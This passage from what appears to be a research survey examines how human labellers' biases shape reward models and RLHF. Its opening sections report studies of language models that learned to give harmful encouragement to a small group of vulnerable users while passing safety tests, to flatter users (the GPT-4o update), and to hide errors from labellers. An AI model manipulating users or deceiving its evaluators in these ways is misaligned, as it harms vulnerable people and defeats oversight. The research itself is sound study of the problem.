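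In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give those users such encouragement and behaved appropriately with the rest. This behaviour is hard to detect by sampling, because a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a user from the vulnerable 2%.

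However, the researchers made the vulnerable users easy to recognise. They told the language model that wrote the users' backgrounds to suggest that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real people give less consistent clues. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the setting about risky choices is unrealistic, because its simulated users have a good experience after making the harmful choice. The study shows that a model can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users if they are distinguishable and their ratings reward this behaviour. It can't show how many real users would give such ratings.

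The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than they had before training.

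### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' ratings contributed to a failure at OpenAI a few months later. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

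*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's explanation for the model's sycophancy. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trains its models. It said that in a GPT-4o update it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

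This kind of failure is hard to catch before release. If people like flattery when they read it, a trial that records their immediate approval will favour the faulty version. Sycophancy tests like the ones that Williams and colleagues' models passed might also miss the problem. Measuring harm from bad advice or over-reliance would require following users beyond a single conversation.

The case makes Williams and colleagues' basic assumption more believable, because real ratings apparently rewarded unhelpful agreement. But OpenAI's explanation isn't a controlled experiment and doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused. It also gives no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users. OpenAI planned to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to discourage sycophancy, and to add safeguards for honesty.

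### Agreement in newer models

Later research suggests that how willing people are to reward an AI for agreeing when it shouldn't depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared choices on Chatbot Arena with those in Community Alignment, a dataset that collects judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values. The researchers looked at cases where a user had made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. On Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, they chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 2 points.

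Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, including the claims people made.

AI judges can introduce a similar pressure. The same researchers had a model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and opposite criteria that played down each value. They trained a small Llama model against each set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite criteria. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, but it was still small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

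Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026. Labellers who tend to choose the warmer of two answers could therefore lower a model's accuracy, even if they never prefer a false answer to a true one.

The largest effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization* came from personalisation, which needs no further training. Chatbots with a memory often receive a description of the user along with each message. The researchers gave 14 models a paragraph about an invented user, then a message from that user inviting unwarranted agreement. The description raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else had little effect.

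Previous conversations had a smaller effect. A long conversation that revealed a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from a different person. One about science, mathematics and coding slightly lowered it. The description also had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message.

Labellers who judge answers without a user description would miss this effect. A model could seem frank enough to them but become more agreeable when given information about the user. It is uncertain how often this happens in real use, because the study used invented users and messages designed to provoke sycophancy. The study also relied on an AI judge to grade the answers, although the judge matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of a test sample.

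The effect of personalisation is the finding in this section with the best support on recent models. The 14 models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as older ones, and another 2026 study, by Shomik Jain and colleagues, also found that user profiles and earlier conversation increased agreement. Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, so their figures aren't estimates for current systems. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on the same tasks, but labellers may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

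### Misleading people without intending to

None of these results requires a model to have a plan to fool people, though the word "deceptive" may suggest one. Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The assistant that hides errors fits this definition even if it has no concept of a labeller. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found "unintended", meaning that the developers did not set out to produce it.

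Selection alone can explain how models learn to mislead people. Suppose labellers accept one style of wrong answer 41% of the time and another 65% of the time. Training then makes the second style more common, just as it amplifies a small preference for agreement, so labellers accept more wrong answers. This process doesn't require any intent or knowledge on the model's part.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of a plan by giving their trained models a private space to reason before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with a strategy for influencing the user. More often, it contained arguments that the behaviour rewarded in training was the right thing to do, even though training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. A developer who searched such reasoning for an admission of deceit could find none and wrongly conclude that the model's answers were trustworthy.

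## Can a known human bias reveal more about what a person wants?

Lang and colleagues' proposal to model what labellers believed would, at best, undo the damage from mistaken beliefs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) go further in *Human irrationality*, arguing that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about what that person wants than a perfectly rational person's could, provided the program learning from it has a correct model of the bias. Working out what someone wants from what they choose or do is called reward inference.

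Suppose option A gives 10 points now, while option B gives 6 now and either 5 or 9 later, and only the person choosing knows which. A rational person values B at 11 or 15 and chooses it either way, so a learner can't infer the later amount from the choice. Someone who counts later points at half their worth values B at 8.5 or 10.5. They choose A if the later amount is 5 and B if it is 9, so a learner that knows about this bias can infer the amount from their choice.

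When the person takes A, a learner that assumes the person is rational wrongly infers that B is worth less than 10 in total, which would make the later payoff less than 4, when it is actually 5.

The choice separates the two cases only if the person's bias makes them count later points at between about 44% and 80% of their value. Someone who counts them at 90% takes B in both cases, and someone who counts them at 40% takes A in both.

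Also, the rational person's choice was uninformative only because A's value did not fall between the two possible values of B. If A were worth 13 points, the rational person would take A when B was worth 11 and B when it was worth 15, while the person who halves later points would always take A. A developer who can choose which options to offer may therefore not need the bias to learn what a person wants.

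### Measuring what a choice reveals

Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which is how much someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their preferences θ:

I(θ; behaviour) = H(θ) − H(θ | behaviour).

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values of θ. With two equally likely payoffs, it is 1 bit. The rational person's choice does not reduce this uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0. The choice of the person who halves later points removes it, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

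Noise can also be informative. If someone follows the Bradley-Terry model with κ = 1, they take A 27% of the time when B is worth 11 and 0.7% of the time when it is worth 15. One choice then gives about 0.13 bits, and enough repeated choices would show which value is right. Chan and colleagues prove an extreme version of this, in which one option is always better. A rational person always takes that option, however much better it is, but the frequency of a noisy person's mistakes reveals the exact difference. A reward model uses the same principle when it turns a 73% majority into a score gap of 1.

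A person's mistakes can show how strongly they prefer one option over another only if the mistakes become rarer as the preference gets stronger. Someone who prefers B but clicks the wrong button one time in five would choose A 20% of the time whether the preference was slight or strong, so the error rate wouldn't help us tell which it was.

A program could copy a rational person who would take B whatever the later payoff, but Chan and colleagues argue that copying fails when circumstances change. If A rose to 13 points, a program that had only learned to take B couldn't determine whether B was still the better choice.

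### Eight simulated biases

Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, because experimenters can't assign biases to real people or observe their true preferences directly. A rational simulated person values a situation s by the formula

V(s) = the highest expected value of r + γV(s′) that any action offers,

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the weight on the future. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

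| Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Noise | Makes mistakes, mostly when the options are close |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable the results of actions are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Prospect bias | Responds less to each extra point of gain or loss, and may weigh losses more than gains |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
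| Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

The first test used 20 random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible sets of preferences. The learner knew the person's bias and saw up to 30 steps of behaviour. For every bias except prospect bias, the learner inferred preferences better from at least one strength of the bias than from rational behaviour. Optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control and noise.

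Many other bias strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The researchers compared the best strength of each bias with rationality, so the result shows that some amount of most biases can help, but not that a typical person's amount does. The name "illusion of control" is also misleading here, because at the most useful setting the simulated person underestimates control, treating a 90% chance of one outcome and a 10% chance of another as roughly 55% and 45%.

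Results were similar in a small grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. At some points near a hole, a rational person steps away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so their move reveals which reward they prefer.

In the third test, a simulated driver wanted to merge into a lane with two slower cars while keeping up speed. The driver's preference for speed had one of four possible strengths, so there were 2 bits to learn. The last two columns come from a second inference method, which the researchers tried with one of the four preferences. A driving score of 1 is optimal, and 0 is the score for driving straight ahead at constant speed.

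| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred preferences to the true ones | Score when driving by the inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.81 bits | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.350 | 0.86 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever their preference. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The information figures are what we would expect if drivers with two of the four preferences overtook when planning three steps ahead, and drivers with only one of the four did so when planning five.

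The driver that planned three steps ahead was the most informative, but the preferences inferred from the one that planned five steps ahead produced better driving. The second method also began its search at the true preferences, which no real learner could do. Each step lasted a tenth of a second, so even the most far-sighted driver planned less than a second ahead and was far from fully rational.

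### The cost of the wrong model

Chan and colleagues also had the learner assume that every person was rational apart from noise, the usual assumption in reward inference. When the person had a different bias, the learner's estimate could end up worse than its initial guess. In the ice world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond their planning range. The learner then infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, or more.

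The measure used, log loss, heavily penalises confident mistakes, and lower scores are better. With two equally likely possibilities, a learner that makes no inference scores 0.69, and one that gives the truth a 1% chance scores 4.6. Still, using the wrong model did far more harm than any difference between the biases, which is probably the more important result for a developer.

An approximate model often avoids most of this harm. In the example with options A and B, a learner that thinks the person counts later points at 60%, when the true figure is 50%, still interprets both choices correctly. In the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming noisy rationality. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model to benefit from a bias rather than just avoid being misled by it.

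Even a precise model of a person's bias may not be enough to reveal what they want. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study people who discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). They prove that, in nearly any task with a limited number of steps, different preferences can lead such a person to behave identically but call for different actions from someone who discounts consistently. Unlimited observations of the same task would not distinguish between those preferences.

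A variation on the earlier example shows why. B could offer either 6 points now and 9 later, or 8 now and 5 later. Someone who halves later points values both at 10.5, so their choices between B and a number of points now can't show which one B offers. But someone who counts later points in full would need to know which it is when choosing between B and 14 points now, because the first totals 15 and the second 13. Chan and colleagues' learners avoided this problem partly because they chose from a short list of possible preferences.

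It can also be unclear what the person wants. In Skalse and Abate's example, with k = 1, joining a gym is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16 and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Before joining, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Observing them more closely wouldn't settle which of the two choices a helpful system should respect.

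### People who teach exaggerate

People sometimes act inefficiently on purpose to inform others. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had online workers cross a grid to a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the worker 2 points, and the workers knew which colours were safe. Some workers only had to earn points. Others also knew that another person would watch their route and use what it taught them on a different grid.

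Among the 58 people whose data the researchers kept, those who were only earning points took efficient routes, while those who were teaching walked over several safe colours and often doubled back. The teachers revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but earned about as many points. A standard inference algorithm learned the true values of the tiles better from the teachers, even though it treated everyone as simply doing the task.

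Ho and colleagues model a teacher as choosing a route with probability proportional to

(the chance that a watcher would infer the right preference from it)^α,

where α is how hard the teacher tries to be clear. Say half the people heading for goal X go up first, compared with 20% of those heading for goal Y, and the rest go right first. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, a watcher who sees someone go up will think there is a 71% chance that they want X, compared with 38% for someone who goes right. A teacher heading for X would then go up first 65% of the time with α = 1 and 96% of the time with α = 5. In an experiment with three goals, teachers took the more revealing route on 1.82 of every three relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were not teaching.

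Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, warn against expecting people to teach, even though a learner might seem to gain more by doing so. Their example is a robot learning whether people may walk on the grass. If they may, someone who is just walking uses the pavement half the time, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees a person on the pavement. It becomes certain that the grass is forbidden if it expects a teacher, but only 67% sure if it expects an ordinary walker.

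A learner that expects a teacher when there is none provably never does better than one that fails to recognise a real teacher, and it usually does worse. An ordinary learner, which doesn't expect teaching, does at least as well with teachers as with non-teachers. With non-teachers, it also does at least as well as a learner that expects teaching, because it correctly assumes that they aren't teaching.

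Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile data. The learner that expected teaching did slightly worse than the ordinary learner, but not significantly, even with people who were trying to teach. Only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, which would still have beaten the ordinary learner, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

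The teaching model nevertheless predicted these people's behaviour better. Milli and Dragan show mathematically that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse conclusions about preferences. So a developer can't validate a model of a bias just by checking how well it predicts people's choices.

Their advice to expect ordinary behaviour can be reconciled with Chan and colleagues' warning about assuming rationality, because the two concern different kinds of behaviour. A teacher's detour over safe tiles leads an ordinary learner towards the right answer, so the learner loses little by ignoring the teacher's intention. Short-sighted behaviour, however, misleads the learner.

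### From actions to comparisons of text

Labellers who compare two finished answers don't have to plan ahead or predict the results of their actions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) points out that a false belief about the results of actions distorts demonstrations but not comparisons of completed routes. So when labellers can see both answers in full, biases such as the illusion of control may neither mislead a learner nor help it.

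A preference for long answers affects comparisons, but knowing about it doesn't always help. Suppose the shorter of two answers is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse, and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. One unbiased choice gives 0.16 bits of information about which answer is better. Now suppose labellers add 2 points to the longer answer, and the developer knows this. If a labeller still chooses the shorter answer, the chance that it is better is 85%, up from 73% without the bias. But labellers rarely choose the shorter answer, and choosing the longer one reveals very little, so the average information falls to 0.07 bits.

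The same bias can help when one answer is clearly better. If the shorter answer is either 1 or 3 points better, the bias makes the choice less predictable and raises the average information from 0.07 to 0.16 bits. Developers could get the same benefit from unbiased labellers by choosing pairs of answers closer in quality.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result for yes/no decisions, which can reveal more about what a person wants when the facts are uncertain. Everyone would release a traveller who certainly doesn't have a dangerous disease, so that decision reveals nothing about how they weigh freedom against public health. Their decision about a traveller who might be infected does reveal something about this. If someone quarantines travellers whenever the chance of infection exceeds a personal threshold, and the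 cases are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about 74 decisions are enough to find that threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the number rises to about 740. The result also holds for some biased people, such as a doctor who considers only blood pressure and heart rate, if the learner knows what the doctor ignores.

Close comparisons of text may therefore be the most informative, but wrong labels on them also did the most damage in Wu's experiment. To use them well, a developer would need to know how strongly each labeller favours length or confidence. Choices alone generally aren't enough to work this out, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

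## Can a learner discover a person's biases from behaviour?

A learner that already knows a person's bias can correct for it and sometimes benefit from it, but usually a learner sees only the person's behaviour. Suppose a labeller picks the longer answer in every comparison. The table gives four explanations for this, and most people would find the last one the most believable.

| What the labeller wants | How the labeller chooses |
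|---|---|
| Longer answers | Picks the answer they want most |
| Shorter answers | Picks the answer they want least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a rule of picking the longer answer |
| Correct answers | Takes length as a sign of accuracy |

All four predict the same choices, but they would lead a developer to train very different models. A developer who believed the top row would train a model to write at length, while one who believed the second row would train it to be brief.

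Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem arises with any behaviour. They treat behaviour as depending on two unknowns, a person's preferences R and a planner p, which turns preferences into actions. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, because p could be a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation doesn't help, since this is true even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

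The Bradley-Terry model contains a small version of the problem. If labellers choose answer A 73% of the time, κ may be 1 and A one point better. The data fit equally well if κ = 2 and A is half a point better, or if κ = −1 and A is one point worse. Developers rule out the last possibility by assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is natural and easy to overlook, but the choices themselves don't support it.

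Without an assumption of this kind, a learner can't act safely on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the learner does, its loss would be at least half the maximum under some possible preferences.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the person's preferences and the planner that turns them into behaviour. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the preferences makes this program produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of what the person does.

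The explanation with no preferences is close to that minimum, because it consists of the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore what the person wants. An explanation in which the person is perfectly rational is almost as short. It gives one point to whatever the person would do and none to anything else, then has the person pick the highest-scoring action. If we reverse the scores and have the person pick the lowest, we get an explanation of about the same length in which the person is perfectly anti-rational.

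A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer than one that gives them no preferences, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so a description of the behaviour doesn't specify which ones are. If the sensible explanation were just 20 bits longer, and a learner halved an explanation's probability for every bit, it would rate the sensible one about a million times less likely than the one with no preferences.

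Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but don't prove it. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. But choosing that language would be another way of adding the missing assumption. A further result holds however complicated the sensible explanation is. If we reverse both a person's true preferences and how the planner uses them, the new explanation fits equally well and is about as simple. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

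In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. Seeing how she made the decision could show which explanation is right, but only if we knew what each step in her thinking represented. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, if we assume she is trying to get what she wants.

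Every day, people judge what others want and how rational they are, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about these things that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. A learner needs similar assumptions, so researchers have tried to find weak ones that are still enough to infer a person's biases.

### Choosing from a list of biases

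One option is to list the plausible biases in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for procrastination and false beliefs. In their main example, someone taking the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This makes little sense for a rational person, who could have gone to a nearer branch if they wanted a doughnut.

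Temptation can explain it. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, as in the gym example. A doughnut is worth 10 points immediately and −8 points one step later, and the café is worth 10 points one step after arrival. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five steps away.

| Where the person is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 10/7 = 1.4 |
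| At the shop door | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

The person sets off for the café but changes their mind at the door. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if they don't foresee this and sophisticated if they do. A sophisticated person prefers a seven-step route that avoids the shop, because the café is then still worth 10/9, or about 1.1.

The learner in this study considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and calculates how likely each is given the person's route. In one test, the person went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took the long way to the café on a third. The learner calculated a 59% probability that they preferred the café, because the detour could be explained as a way to avoid temptation. A learner that did not account for temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

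Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check this against, so they compared the learner's conclusions with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this majority as support for the model, but 27 out of 50 is too close to an even split to be much evidence.

Even when a learner considers only a short list of biases, several explanations can fit the same behaviour. The detour also passes a noodle shop, and the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. When 71 people wrote their own explanations for one of the two routes, they gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The learner ranked the explanations similarly, so its ranking did reflect the ambiguity, but it can't discover a bias that isn't on its list.

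### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list. They used a neural network as the planner, so that it could learn how a person turns preferences into actions. They assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out reversed preferences, so each version of their method added another assumption:

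- **Known preferences.** The network first learns from tasks where the developer knows what the person wants. It then uses what it has learned about their planning to infer their preferences elsewhere.
- **Near-rational behaviour.** The network first learns to plan like a rational person. It then adjusts its planning and its estimate of the preferences together until they match the behaviour.

The researchers tested both on 12 simulated people moving around grids. One was rational, and five each had a different bias: naive procrastination, sophisticated procrastination, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. The other six were versions of these that also made random errors. The table shows the points a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred preferences, as a share of the maximum. The averages for the two groups of six come from the published results for each simulated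 person.

| How the learner modelled planning | No random errors | Random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumed rational apart from noise | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known preferences | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumed rational | 96% | 48% | 72% |

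On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. But when people made no random errors, learning did no better than assuming they were rational. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because people with a mild bias still tend to reach the best square eventually, which reveals where that square is. Learning helped most with procrastinators who also made random errors. In that case, the network that had learned from known preferences scored about 99%, compared with 76% for the one that assumed people were rational apart from random errors.

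A neural network only approximates planning, which can lower its score. For the rational person without random errors, an exact calculation scored 98%, while the network that learned from known preferences scored 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems too strong, because the loss is 11 points and the average benefit over assuming noisy rationality is 10. The exact calculation also did badly whenever its assumption was far from true, scoring 9% for a person who was rational apart from random errors.

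The near-rational start was essential. Without it, the network predicted the rational person's actions on new grids better than any other version (72% correct, compared with 64% with the start), but the preferences it inferred earned only 3% of the possible points. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since the network found an explanation that fitted the behaviour well but revealed almost nothing about what the person wanted.

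These results come from simulated people whose bias never changed, and the learner had 8,000 examples of each one's plans. Real people may use different shortcuts in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. How someone plans when their preferences are known could then be a poor guide to how they behave in other tasks.

### Fitting only the amount of noise

A more modest approach keeps the assumption of noisy rationality and estimates only κ. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests this for three types of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, and signals that tell a robot when to stop. The researchers told people which preferences to act on, then found the κ that made their feedback most likely. They needed known preferences because, as in the 73% example, choices alone can't separate κ from the strength of a preference.

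When simulated people chose very noisily, fitting κ led to significantly better decisions than using the default of 1, and did almost as well as using the true κ. Fitting κ also helped with short-sighted people and those who cared only about the best moment, although κ describes neither bias. However, a learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better. Fitting κ didn't help with optimists, and the value that suited them in one task often didn't suit them in another.

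The study also tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of preferences. It made the controls slip so that demonstrations would be difficult, and fitting κ improved what the learner inferred from them. Fitting κ made little difference to comparisons, which people got nearly right anyway. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could also choose which type of feedback to request. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a learner that overestimates how reliable people's demonstrations are will keep requesting them.

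Overestimating κ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose answer A is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse than B, and a labeller picks A.

| Labeller's true κ | κ the learner assumes | Learner's confidence that A is better | How often the labeller is right | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% | 73% | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 99% | 0.32 |

A learner that ignored the choice would have a log loss of 0.69, so overestimating κ is worse than learning nothing, while underestimating it only makes the learner too cautious. A developer who is unsure how careful the labellers are should assume they are less careful than they seem.

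The best type of feedback also depends on κ. Demonstrations were the most informative when people chose carefully, because each one is a choice among all possible routes, but comparisons were more informative when people chose noisily. A careless demonstration may follow a route that reveals nothing, whereas the learner can pick two routes so that even a careless choice between them is useful.

### What does a slightly wrong model cost?

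In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming noisy rationality did more harm than any of the biases themselves. No model of a person will ever be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences.

Suppose someone can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 and prefers low settings. The learner's model of this person is right except in a tiny range near 1. The model gives that range a one-in-a-trillion chance of being picked, but the person has an odd attraction to it and picks it one time in a thousand. The model is off by only about 0.02 in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of distance also used in RLHF. But if the learner sees only one setting and it falls in that range, the learner will conclude that the person likes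 high settings, which is close to the largest error it could make.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any set of observations and any model, however small the model's error, as long as people choose from a continuous range. However, the person's oddity has to coincide exactly with what the learner happens to see. In the dial example, the learner would see an ordinary setting 999 times out of 1,000. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the worst case unlikely in practice, and they prove a milder bound under an extra condition:

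average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the same preferences. The constant c describes how quickly the model's fit worsens as the preferences move away from the best-fitting ones. With plenty of data, the model's fit at the true preferences falls short of perfect by D, so no other preferences can improve it by more than D. If moving a distance d from the best-fitting preferences worsens the fit by at least (c/2)d², the best-fitting preferences must lie within √(2D/c) of the true ones. With D = 0.02 and c = 0.5, that distance is about 0.28.

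The condition fails if an action suits people with weak or strong preferences but not those in between. An observer then can't tell from the action whether the person's preferences are weak or strong, and a slight error in the model could change the inference from one to the other. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, so such cases can arise in simple settings.

The bound can also be too loose to use. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound D with a formula that depends on how much weight the person gives to the future and how much the model assumes they give. Suppose there are five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the person gives each further step 90% of the weight of the one before, and the model assumes 98%. The formula then guarantees only that D is below 400. Even a model that gave every action the person took a one-in-a-million chance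 would have a D of at most 14. The theory supports the idea that better models of people lead to better inferences, but a developer can't use it to work out how good a model has to be.

Experimental results were more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then had a learner infer the pad's location from the imitator's flights. The learner's estimates steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect skill towards the imitator's actual behaviour. But the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers could move its model directly towards the correct one. Developers trying to improve a model of real labellers don't know the correct model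 in advance.

Small errors in preferences can still lead to bad decisions, because a new situation may magnify them. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a different standard. They ask when a learner with the wrong model and unlimited data would still rank every course of action correctly. Let f be the learner's model, which turns preferences into behaviour, and g the person's real way of choosing. If f would lead to the right ranking for people who really behaved that way, then using f in place of g is harmless exactly when

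g(R) = f(t(R)) for all preferences R,

where t is a change to the preferences that never alters the ranking. In other words, the person must behave as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences.

By this standard, assuming the wrong κ is harmless, but missing a bias may not be. A labeller with κ = 2 behaves like one with κ = 1 whose scores are all twice as large, and doubling every score doesn't change the ranking. The overconfidence in the earlier example therefore comes from having too little data. But a labeller who adds 2 points to the longer answer behaves like an unbiased person with different preferences, who may rank the answers differently.

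Skalse and Abate's condition is either met or not, so it does not distinguish a bias that reverses one close ranking from a bias that reverses all of them. Hong and colleagues' bound does distinguish small errors from large ones, but it is less informative about the decisions that follow.

People's behaviour can also change with experience, so a fixed model of it becomes inaccurate. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning a task. They consider people whose average loss approaches that of the best strategy in hindsight, and people whose choices gradually become noisily rational. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This approach might suit labellers who improve with practice, like the fact-checkers in Jain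 and colleagues' study. It is less useful for a labeller who favours longer answers, because practice may not remove that bias if nobody tells them when they are wrong.

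## Do training methods for language models gain from modelling labellers' errors?

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner could sometimes infer more from a biased person than from a rational one. A training method for language models would benefit from bias in the same sense if it produced a better model from biased labels than from unbiased ones. Most experiments on language models only test whether a method does better than ordinary training on the same flawed labels, which it can do by undoing some of the damage those flaws cause.

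### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

Developers usually use one value of κ for a whole dataset, and the work on fitting κ described earlier used one for each type of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own. One of their examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If an AI judge thinks a choice reflects a bias like this one, κ falls:

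κ = σ(k(θ − D)),

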